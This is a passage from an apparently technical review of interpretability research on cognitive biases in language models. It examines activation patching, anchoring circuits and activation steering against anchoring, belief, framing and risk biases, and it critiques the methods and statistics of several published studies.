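*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a contrast closer to the bias itself. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, it compares activations that lead to correct answers with activations that lead to belief-biased ones. The resulting direction is at least based on labels for the bias, though it may also reflect which syllogisms are difficult.

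None of these studies trains a probe to distinguish anchored from unanchored answers, or tests a probe for one classic cognitive bias on another. For anchoring, Owusu and colleagues instead trace the pathways through which the anchor number reaches the answer.

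## Which parts of a model carry the pull of an anchor?

To find how attention heads carry an anchor's influence to the answer, researchers overwrite activations while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. For anchoring in text, they have done this only in open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two versions of a prompt and three runs of the model.

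1. In the clean run, the model processes one version, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the other version and gives a different answer.
3. In the restored run, the model processes the corrupted version again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards the clean one, the activation carries some of the difference between the two prompts. Che and Li's removal test works this way. For anchoring, the clean run would use the prompt without the anchor, and the corrupted run would use the prompt with it.

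The corrupted version can be a second prompt or the first prompt with random noise added to some tokens. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that using a second prompt has the advantage that the model really produces every patched value. They also point out that the choice of second prompt largely determines what the experiment measures. If only one of the prompts has a sentence about a slot machine, patching will pick up the effect of the whole sentence as well as that of the number.

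### Tracing the anchor in SynAnchors

Huang, Bie and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten SynAnchors questions that had anchored it. Six presented the anchor in a comparison question, and four presented it as an irrelevant number. The clean prompts contained the anchor. They corrupted each prompt by adding noise to selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored the activations of one token in one layer at a time.

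Their score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\Delta D = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

Each *P* is the model's distribution over the next token. If the divergence from the clean run is 1.2 after the noise and 0.9 after the restoration, the restored activation scores 0.3.

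On comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the attention modules, but only before the middle layers. They mattered no more than the subject of the question. The model's reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. Irrelevant numbers had less effect than the subject. Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is still combining neighbouring tokens into words and phrases.

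The experiment shows roughly when information leaves the anchor's position, but the anchor could still change the estimate in later layers. Once attention heads have copied information from the anchor's position to later positions, restoring the anchor's position no longer changes the answer. Almost any word early in a prompt should therefore seem to matter only in early layers. The score also counts any change in the distribution, whether or not it moves the answer towards the anchor.

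### Removing the anchor from the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's influence without looking inside the model. He divided each prompt into four fields: the scene (such as a spinning wheel), the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. He deleted fields in every possible combination to make 16 versions of the prompt, and for each one recorded the model's log-probability for every answer from 0 to 100 per cent.

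The anchor's Banzhaf value for an answer is its average contribution over the eight combinations of the other fields:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S}\left[v(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here *S* is a set of other fields and *v* is the log-probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the fields in brackets. Calculating *v* for all 16 versions of the prompt makes the value exact, but some of these versions are strange. For example, without the anchor field, the comparison question has no number to compare the percentage with.

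The six models were small and fairly old, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. High anchors mostly raised their expected answers, by a median of about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The attribution often did not match this behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, expected answers usually rose with the high anchor while the anchor's average Banzhaf value fell.

This disagreement may arise because Valencia-Clavijo averages the anchor's contribution over all 101 answers, so gains for some answers can cancel losses for others. If a high anchor added 1 to the log-probability of every answer above 50 per cent and subtracted 1 from every answer below it, the average would be zero despite strong anchoring. Measuring how the contribution changes as the answers get larger would avoid this cancellation. Even then, the method could only show how much the anchor matters, and Valencia-Clavijo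 makes no claim about the internal mechanism.

### Attribution patching

Finding the mechanism means testing far more activations than Huang, Bie and colleagues did. Exact patching needs a separate run for each connection between a model's components, and even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates how fast a chosen score changes with each activation. For the connection from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

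$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* in the clean and corrupted runs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss *L* with respect to the input of *v*. If the output is a single number that rises by 2, and the loss increases by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6.

This assumes that the slope stays the same between the two runs. If the loss is flat near the clean value and rises steeply further on, the estimate is close to zero even though the patch would have a large effect. The integrated-gradients version reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts. In one test on GPT-2 small, the basic method had to select 1,000 connections before they recovered any of the model's behaviour, while the averaged version did not have this problem.

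Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching sometimes selected worse sets of connections than the approximation did. One reason may be that both methods score each connection separately, so they can miss connections that duplicate each other.

### Components and connections

Researchers can score components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them. Each component's output reaches every component in later layers through the residual stream. Suppose one head's output reaches 300 later components, but the anchor affects the answer through only two of those connections. Scoring connections can identify those two, while selecting the head includes all 300.

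No single head seems to be responsible for anchoring, at least in models that process images. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) studied two models whose estimates of a surface's slant were anchored instead of varying smoothly with the picture. Removing any one of the 576 heads in the smaller model or the 784 in the larger one did not eliminate the anchoring. The effect could be spread over many heads, or a few heads could be able to replace each other.

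### A multiple-choice test of anchoring

Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching to find the connections that carry an anchor's effect. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers: the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one question the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The prompt begins with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that shows one of the anchors.

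The control prompt replaces the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so every later word stays at the same position and the two runs can be compared activation by activation. This is a cleaner contrast than adding noise, because only the number changes.

For each prompt, Owusu and colleagues calculated

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

where a logit is the model's score for the letter of an option before it turns the scores into probabilities. An anchor that makes its own option more attractive lowers *m*. A drop of 1 multiplies the odds of the anchor against the correct answer by *e*, or about 2.7.

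The table gives the shift in the expected answer as a share of the range between the two anchors. Its last column shows how often the low anchor lowered the expected answer and the high anchor raised it.

| Model | Shift: low / high anchor | Change in *m*: low / high anchor | Both shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 / +0.134 | −1.28 / −2.29 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 / +0.202 | −3.69 / −7.10 | 66% |
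| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 / +0.042 | −0.12 / −0.31 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 / +0.023 | −0.78 / −1.41 | 58% |

All four models showed anchoring on average, but it was much weaker in Llama. The effect also depended on the number of options. With two options, both anchors pulled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the expected direction on 2 per cent of questions.

The change in *m* only partly tracks the shift in the expected answer. For high anchors, the rank correlation between the two across questions was 0.73 to 0.75 in the base models, but 0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Connections that explain *m* in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may therefore explain little of how high anchors shift its answers.

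### How much of the effect a circuit recovers

A circuit here is a set of high-scoring components or connections. To test one, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the anchored run. If the circuit carries the whole effect, keeping it free of the anchor should be enough to preserve the control answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the gap it recovers:

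$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

Suppose *m* is 2.0 for the control prompt and −0.5 for the anchored prompt. If a circuit gives 1.5, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{1.5 - (-0.5)}{2.0 - (-0.5)} = \frac{2.0}{2.5} = 0.8$$

so it recovers 80 per cent of the gap. In Che and Li's terms, this is close to a removal test. An installation test would put anchored activations only in the circuit and check how far *m* falls.

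A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so Owusu and colleagues measured it at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model, and calculated the area under the curve. The area is 1 if even a method's smallest circuits recover the whole gap.

| What the method scores | Basic attribution patching | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.36–0.67 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Connections | 0.84–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 |

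Across four models and two anchors, sets of connections selected with integrated gradients scored at least 0.915, while random sets scored 0.25 to 0.33.

These figures are weaker evidence for a small circuit than they appear. A method that recovered nothing with 5 per cent of connections and everything with 10 per cent would still score 0.925, because the smallest circuits take up so little of the curve. The faithfulness of the 5 per cent circuits is more informative. It ranged from 0.41 for low anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1.07 for high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random sets of connections of the same size recovered almost nothing, so the selected connections matter.

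Owusu and colleagues interpret the advantage of connections over components as a sign that anchoring depends on pathways rather than isolated "biased" components. But Mueller and colleagues found the same advantage on tasks such as arithmetic and grammar-like name completion, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing connections. The advantage therefore reflects the method more than it reflects anchoring.

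The important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of Llama models but in the middle to late layers of Qwen models. The Llama result agrees with the tracing by Huang, Bie and colleagues, but the Qwen result counts against a general rule that anchoring happens in the early layers. In both families, connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks were overrepresented. In Qwen2.5-7B, they made up about 5 per cent of all connections but 30 per cent of those in the high-anchor circuit. Attention heads may move the number while feed-forward blocks transform it, although these counts don't show what any connection does.

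### Do low and high anchors use the same connections?

In each model, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits shared 66 to 71 per cent of their connections when each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. Two random sets of that size would share about 5 per cent. The circuits of a base model and its instruction-tuned version shared 64 to 66 per cent.

Even when two circuits overlap, one may not reproduce the behaviour of the other. Hanna and colleagues found two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 small had a moderate overlap of 0.58. The first task's circuit recovered 0.61 of the behaviour on the second task, but the second task's circuit recovered only 0.20 on the first. Owusu and colleagues therefore also tested each circuit on the opposite anchor and on the other version of the model. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5 per cent of connections.

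| Tested on | Circuit found on the same model and anchor | On the same model, opposite anchor | On the other version, same anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
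| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Circuits mostly transferred well between low and high anchors, which suggests that a model handles both in much the same way. They transferred less reliably between base and tuned versions. For low anchors in the Qwen base model, faithfulness fell from 0.917 with the model's own circuit to 0.291 with the tuned model's. Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning keeps the general location of the pathways but changes which connections matter most.

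Unstable rankings of the connections could explain part of the variation. On low anchors, the tuned Llama model's low-anchor circuit recovered 0.408 of the gap, about half as much as its high-anchor circuit did. The tuned Qwen model's low-anchor circuit did badly on the base model's low anchors, but its high-anchor circuit recovered 0.777 of the same gap. Repeatedly splitting the questions in half, ranking the connections on one half and testing them on the other, would show how much these figures vary by chance.

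Values above 1 are also a problem. With the numbers in the earlier example, a faithfulness of 1.863 would mean an *m* of about 4.2, more than twice the control value of 2.0. The circuit would favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does without an anchor. Owusu and colleagues capped these values at 1 before calculating the area under the curve, which hides the overshoot. A second measure from Mueller and colleagues, the area between the curve and 1, counts overshoot as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends this measure for explaining everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour, so it would suit research on bias.

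### Is it an anchoring circuit?

The comparison with random connections shows that the selected ones matter for this task, but they might matter equally for others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) checked for this with five attention heads selected for their effect on a copying task. Their average effect on copying was 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But it was only 0.14 larger than their effect on arithmetic, a difference within the normal range for random heads. A similar check for anchoring would test the circuit on ordinary questions without an anchor.

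Anchors may act through a more general mechanism. Gupta and colleagues tested five models by restoring attention heads to the values they had without a hint. In three of them, restoring a single set of eight heads per model reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answer changes caused by four kinds of hint, while restoring random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. In the two models where they tried it, restoring heads selected without using one kind of hint still reversed most of the changes caused by that kind.

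None of these hints was a numerical anchor, but Owusu and colleagues' anchor, like the hints, draws attention to one option in a multiple-choice question. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so researchers could patch the eight heads on the slot-machine prompts. If patching them removed most of the anchoring, the circuit would probably be a general one for following hints.

The model might also choose the anchor because it appears twice, once in the slot-machine sentence and once among the options. A model that favours repeated numbers would choose 49 after reading 49, even if its estimate had not moved. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) observed such copying after printing ratings on street photographs and asking models to rate the pictures. In one mode, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the printed rating every time it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Offering options near the anchor but not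 the anchor itself would distinguish copying from a pull on the estimate.

Shalankin's study also used probes to examine the activations of five models. The probes could identify the printed number almost perfectly in every model, including Gemma-4-E4B, where the number explained only 18 per cent of the variation in ratings. Since the study didn't alter any activations, it can't show which layers cause the number to change the rating.

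Open-ended answers may work differently from multiple choice. A model that writes "about 35 days" has to produce the number itself, possibly after several sentences of reasoning. Without option letters, *m* has no direct equivalent. Gupta and colleagues found that the attention heads they identified played only a modest role in sycophancy when models answered freely.

The circuits also don't yet provide a remedy for anchoring. The faithfulness test takes its anchor-free activations from the control prompt, and anyone who has that prompt can use the model's answer to it instead. A practical method would have to weaken the anchor's influence without a control prompt and without making the model ignore useful information. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75 per cent of the extra wrong answers that bad suggestions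 caused, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy that good suggestions added.

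## Does changing a model's activations reduce the bias?

Unlike patching, steering doesn't need a control version of each new prompt. Researchers calculate a direction from a set of labelled prompts, then subtract it from the model's activations whenever the model runs. This often lowers the number of answers that count as biased. Showing that steering corrects the bias is harder, because the number could also fall if steering damages the model or pushes all its answers the same way.

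### The steering equation

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activation vector **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

where **v** is the direction and *α* is the strength. The remaining layers then process **h′** as usual. A negative *α* adds the direction instead of subtracting it.

Researchers often set **v** to the mean difference in activations between biased and control prompts. Without rescaling, a strength of *α* = 1 moves the average biased activation onto the average control activation. Many researchers rescale **v** to a length of 1, so that *α* is the distance moved, but the same distance can be a small change in one model and a large one in another. Suppose that activations along the direction average 12 for anchored prompts and 8 for unanchored ones, with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting 4 gives the anchored prompts the same average as the unanchored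 ones, but subtracting 20 moves their average to −8, which is eight standard deviations below the unanchored average and far outside the model's normal range.

The effect also depends on the layer. A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can amplify or cancel it, while a change near the end acts almost directly on the scores for the next token. Researchers usually try several layers and strengths and keep the best combination, so they need to test it on items they didn't use to choose it.

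Even a well-chosen direction may leave a bias unchanged, because steering subtracts the same vector from every prompt. Suppose that the later layers simply computed a weighted sum of the activations, with weights **w**. The difference between the treatment and control answers would then be

$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}_T - \alpha\mathbf{v}) - \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}_C - \alpha\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}_T - \mathbf{h}_C)$$

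and the steering cancels out. If a model answers 70 with an anchor and 40 without one, steering might lower the answers to 55 and 25, which are still 30 apart. Real models are not linear, so steering can narrow the gap, but nothing guarantees that it will. An alternative is to remove each activation's whole component along **v**, so that the two prompts no longer differ in that direction.

### CogBias and random directions

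Huang and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with the mean differences in activations between prompts that endorsed a heuristic and prompts that questioned it. They scaled each difference to length 1 and subtracted it at every token position while the model generated its answer. For each family of bias, they used 100 items to test 31 strengths from 0 to 3 at three of the first 16 layers. The bias score (the share of biased answers) fell by 26 to 32 per cent at the best settings.

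Part of this reduction may come from choosing the best of 93 combinations. With 100 answers, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the 93 scores varied independently, the lowest would be about 12 points below the average even if steering did nothing. The real gap is smaller because all the combinations used the same items, but measuring it would require a new set of items.

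The paper's own controls reveal a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues compared each learned direction with 100 random directions of the same length, at a strength of 1.5. The table shows how far the bias score fell.

| Family | Llama: learned | Llama: random | Qwen: learned | Qwen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| Information processing | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
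| Social | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Response | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.122 |

None of the eight differences between learned and random directions is significant, and random directions did slightly better in three. Directions at right angles to the learned ones gave similar results. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned directions as consistently better, by 1.6 per cent overall, but the averages in the table, 0.120 and 0.113, differ by less than one percentage point.

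A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two effects are equal, but random directions should have had almost no effect if the bias depended on the learned direction. The activations of these models have 8,192 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with any given vector.

Directions learned from one family of bias also lowered the score on the others. The average drop was 0.14 when the direction and the items came from the same family and 0.13 when they didn't (*p* = 0.61). In the main text, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions capture something common to many biases. In the appendix, they offer another explanation, that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the score. The results with random directions favour the second explanation, since those directions have no particular connection with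 bias.

### How general disruption could lower a bias score

Changing a model's activations may make it respond less to everything in a prompt, including the trigger for the bias. Suppose a model normally raises its estimate of a project's risk when it reads that a competitor's product failed. If steering damages the model's ability to use the details of the scenario, it may give the same estimate with or without this trigger, but it would also fail to respond to useful information.

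Several other results in CogBias fit this account. Steering worked best in early layers, although the probes were most accurate around layer 40. A disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the model and can do more damage. Steering also worked almost as well on new prompt templates, with a gap of at most 0.22 percentage points. A random direction could produce the same small gap because it isn't fitted to any template, so the gap isn't good evidence here that the steering direction generalises.

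Huang and colleagues also found that the bias scores of Llama and Qwen fell in similar ways as steering became stronger (*r* = 0.62), although the two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.01. They suggest that the models share a functional organisation, but the scores would also fall in similar ways if stronger disturbances did more damage in any model.

The prompts may also have made the models more biased before steering. In a preliminary experiment, the unsteered models had bias scores of 0.54 and 0.57 on the social questions, but on the original questions they had avoided guessing in 90 and 83 per cent of ambiguous cases. The likely reason is that the prompts in the steering experiments included guidance endorsing the heuristic, in this case the use of demographic information as a cue. Steering may therefore partly cancel an instruction to rely on stereotypes,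 which is easier than reducing a bias the model shows without being told to.

### Capability tests at different strengths

According to the abstract of CogBias, steering achieves the 26 to 32 per cent reduction in bias while preserving capability on 25 benchmarks, with negligible losses in Llama. But Huang and colleagues measured bias and capability at different steering strengths. For the capability tests, they chose new strengths that kept at least half of the model's accuracy on factual questions.

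| Family and model | Strength for the headline reduction | Strength for the capability tests | Fall in bias score at that second strength | Average change on 25 benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, Llama | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.062 | +0.1 |
| Judgement, Qwen | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.135 | −19.0 |
| Information processing, Llama | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.047 | +0.3 |
| Information processing, Qwen | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.128 | −10.8 |
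| Social, Llama | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.087 | −0.9 |
| Social, Qwen | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.3 |
| Response, Llama | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.0 |
| Response, Qwen | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.151 | −1.1 |

Steering Llama at a strength of 0.1 lowered its average score on the 25 benchmarks by less than one point, but reduced its bias by only 5 to 9 per cent. The headline reductions in Llama's bias required strengths 16 to 30 times as high, and the benchmark results don't show how much performance it loses at those strengths. In Qwen, steering against judgement biases lowered the benchmark average by 19 points, even at a strength below the one used for the headline result. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by 50.5 points. A hospital that used such a model to avoid anchoring in diagnosis would probably get worse diagnoses.

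The averages may also understate the losses. Llama scored 0.5 per cent on Winogrande, where guessing gives about 50 per cent, which suggests that the scoring method did not detect its answers correctly. A score that low can hardly fall further. Qwen started at 1.5 per cent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and gained 21 points on average when steered, probably because its answer format changed. Without BBH, Qwen's average loss over the four directions rises from 7.8 to 9.0 points.

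The most promising results are for social and response biases in Qwen, where a strength of 0.1 lowered the bias score by about 0.15 and benchmark scores by about one point or less. This small drop in benchmark scores makes general disruption seem a less likely explanation for the reduced bias. But Huang and colleagues tested random directions at a strength of 1.5, so their test doesn't show whether random directions would reduce bias as much at 0.1.

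### Can a broken answer count as unbiased?

Under these scoring rules, a model that gives meaningless replies can count as unbiased. A judgement answer is scored as biased if it differs between the control and treatment prompts, so a model that gives the same meaningless reply to both passes. On the social questions, an answer is biased if it picks a person when the text doesn't give enough information to choose, and a meaningless reply doesn't pick anyone. In the order test, a model is biased only if it chooses the same position twice, so a model that never chooses can't be scored as biased.

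In a preliminary experiment, Huang and colleagues tried strengths of up to 10. The bias score reached zero for every family in both models, at strengths of 3 to 5 in Llama and 7 or 8 in Qwen. They also asked ten simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what 2 + 2 is. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 6.7 per cent at a strength of 0.5, and to zero at 1 and above. Since the models could no longer answer these questions at the strengths that brought the bias score to zero, they are unlikely to have become better at judging probability.

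The collapse did not occur at every setting. In a later check, Qwen answered 60 per cent of factual questions correctly at a steering strength of 2.2. Reading a sample of the steered answers would show how many made sense. A better scoring rule would count unreadable and irrelevant answers separately and include a check that steering leaves answers to control prompts roughly unchanged.

### Steering against belief bias

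Syllogisms are a better test because each one has a correct answer, so a damaged model loses accuracy instead of appearing unbiased. Bertolazzi and colleagues steered models with directions for validity and truth, which they calculated from the models' own answers and did not rescale. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, each direction reversed nearly all of the model's judgements of the corresponding property, but in the early layers it had almost no effect. Each direction could also change judgements of the other property.

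This is good evidence that the directions can control the answers without an extreme change to the activations. It doesn't show that they can correct the bias, because the test always steered the model away from its original answer and so reversed correct answers as well as wrong ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built directions to separate validity from truth, and report that these reduced belief bias and made the models more accurate.

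Valentino, Kim and colleagues studied correction in more detail in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight models with one to nine billion parameters. To calculate the steering direction, they ran each model on 2,400 training examples and subtracted the average activation before wrong answers from the average before correct ones. They steered at the last token of the prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. They used a constant strength for most models, but two didn't respond to this and needed a conditional method.

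| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Constant | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constant | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Constant | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Constant | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conditional (K-CAST) | 77.8 → 92.6 | 17.5 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Conditional (K-CAST) | 85.3 → 85.3 | 7.1 → 5.2 |

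The gains in accuracy are hard to explain by damage to the model. However, the content effect measures more than belief bias. It averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments, and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. If a model called every argument valid, the first difference would be 0 and the second would be 100. Its content effect would therefore be 50, even though content had no effect on its answers.

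Constant steering may have worked partly by correcting such a tendency to favour one answer. Adding the direction generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. Adding a direction from wrong to correct answers should have improved both, so this one probably encoded a tendency to answer "invalid". The best constant strength was negative for some models and positive for others, which would make sense if some models answered "invalid" too often and others answered "valid" too often.

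### Conditional steering

The conditional method uses this trade-off by choosing whether to add or subtract the direction for each argument. A classifier predicts from the model's activations whether the argument is valid. If the prediction is "valid", the method subtracts the direction to make that answer more likely; otherwise it adds the direction. The simpler version, CAST, compares the activations with the averages for valid and invalid arguments. K-CAST instead finds the most similar training examples and takes a majority vote. In Llama 3.2 3B, CAST raised accuracy from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent and K-CAST to 92.6.

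The classifier answers the same question the model is supposed to answer. If it were right 93 per cent of the time and the steering were strong enough to determine the model's answer, the steered model would also be right 93 per cent of the time, whatever its own reasoning. K-CAST should therefore be compared with the classifier's accuracy on its own. If K-CAST does no better, the experiment shows that the activations contain information the model doesn't use, but not that steering corrects the model's reasoning. The method also needs training examples with known correct answers, which don't exist for questions such as how much a manager should spend on advertising.

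Valentino and colleagues examined the side effects of constant steering in three models. Perplexity on English text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose by 2 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B, 4 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 9 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 53.6 per cent in Llama and from 53.6 to 56.4 per cent in Qwen, but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent in Gemma. Gemma also lost more than six points on a second reasoning test. Its accuracy on the syllogisms also fell slightly, so steering reduced Gemma's bias but made its reasoning worse overall.

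### Risk preferences in Gemma

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived a steering direction from a model's choices. They gave Gemma-2-9B 3,000 choices between two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the gamble that Gemma had picked and replaced the other with a random new one. Gambles that Gemma tended to pick stayed in the sequence longer, so how often a kind of gamble appeared showed how much Gemma preferred it. They then described gambles to the model one at a time, recorded its activations, and fitted a regression to predict the preferences from the activations. They used the regression's coefficients as the steering direction.

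Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The four test choices included one between a sure gain of $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of gaining $4,000, and the same choice with losses instead of gains. A direction of the same length based on words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect, which is evidence against general disruption as the cause.

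Steering also shifted Gemma's ratings of the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and trusting a stranger with personal information. The best layer to steer was 39 for choices between gambles but 8 for these ratings, so applying the method to the new task required choosing a new layer.

The strengths ranged from -900 to 900, using vectors of length 1. They can't be compared directly with the strengths in CogBias, because activations can be much longer in one model than in another. Comparing them with the natural spread of Gemma's activations would show whether they are extreme. An extreme push can have a large effect even if changes within the natural range do very little, as happened with Che and Li's feature for unknown names.

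Another possible flaw is the order of the options. The sample prompt lists the gamble as option A and the sure amount as option B. If all the tests used this order, a direction that only favoured the letter A would also seem to increase risk-taking. This is less likely because the direction came from descriptions of single gambles without letters. Testing both orders would rule it out.

Zhu and colleagues tried to control risk preferences, but changing a preference doesn't remove a bias. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 28 per cent of people chose the gamble in the gain frame and 78 per cent in the loss frame. If steering raised both figures by 10 points, to 38 and 88 per cent, the difference between them, which is the framing effect, would still be 50 points.

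### Tipping points

Testing a model only before and after steering shows little of how the effect depends on strength. Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *CBMAS*, varied the strength in small steps and recorded the difference between the scores for two answers:

$$\Delta(\alpha) = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B)$$

The tipping point is the strength at which this difference, Δ, changes sign. If Δ starts at −2 and rises by 0.5 for each unit of strength, the tipping point is 4. The probability of A is 12 per cent without steering, 50 per cent at a strength of 4 and 88 per cent at 8. At temperature 0, the model's answer doesn't change until the strength passes 4, when it switches to A. A study that tested only strengths of 0 and 3 at temperature 0 would therefore find no effect, although the probability of A had risen from 12 to 38 per cent.

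Ismail and colleagues tested a direction for reassuring replies to worried users in GPT-2 Small. When they added the direction at layer 3 and estimated the scores from layer 6, Δ rose steadily with the strength of the addition, while random and perpendicular directions had almost no effect. Adding the direction at layer 0 strongly affected the scores estimated at layer 1, but had much less effect on those estimated at layer 11, the last layer.

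The comparison with random directions shows that the learned direction has a specific effect, but that effect may have nothing to do with reassurance. In the standard prompt, option A is the reassuring reply, and the researchers calculated the direction by comparing prompts that ended with A to prompts that ended with B. A direction that represented only the letter A would therefore pass the same test. Putting the reassuring reply second in half of the prompts would distinguish between the two explanations. The tipping point near zero means only that the model was almost undecided before steering.

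Ismail and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how much steering changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The change was small at the last layer, which they take to mean that the model remained fluent. But the direction also had less effect on the choice by that layer, so the change may have been small because the steering had faded. The experiment covered one token at a time, and effects could build up or disappear over a longer answer.

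The strength of intervention needed also differs between models. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) describes subtracting framing directions from several models' activations. Doing so at moderate strengths reduced one type of framing-related response, especially in Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, while the replies stayed broadly supportive. The intervention had little effect on other models.

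### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) give the most direct comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *CoBRA*, a toolkit for simulating people. They wanted to set a bias to any chosen level, for instance to create a simulated shopper who follows the crowd. They tested four biases in four open models, with two classic experiments for each bias. For prompting, they told the model to pretend that it had the bias at a stated percentage. For steering, they changed the model's activations along directions derived from prompts that told it to pretend it did or did not have the bias. For fine-tuning, they trained one version of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then added a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original model's weights.

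| Measure | Prompting | Steering, constant | Steering, scaled to the activation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of bias scores (maximum 4) | 2.57 | 2.10 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| Rank correlation between setting and score | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Average change per step | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Range on the disease problem | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.92 | 3.04 |

Prompting covered the widest range overall, but steering gave finer control, with jumps in the score from one setting to the next about half as large. When Liu and colleagues applied steering strengths they had set on an insurance question to the disease problem, the levels of framing came out in nearly the right order, with rank correlations above 0.96.

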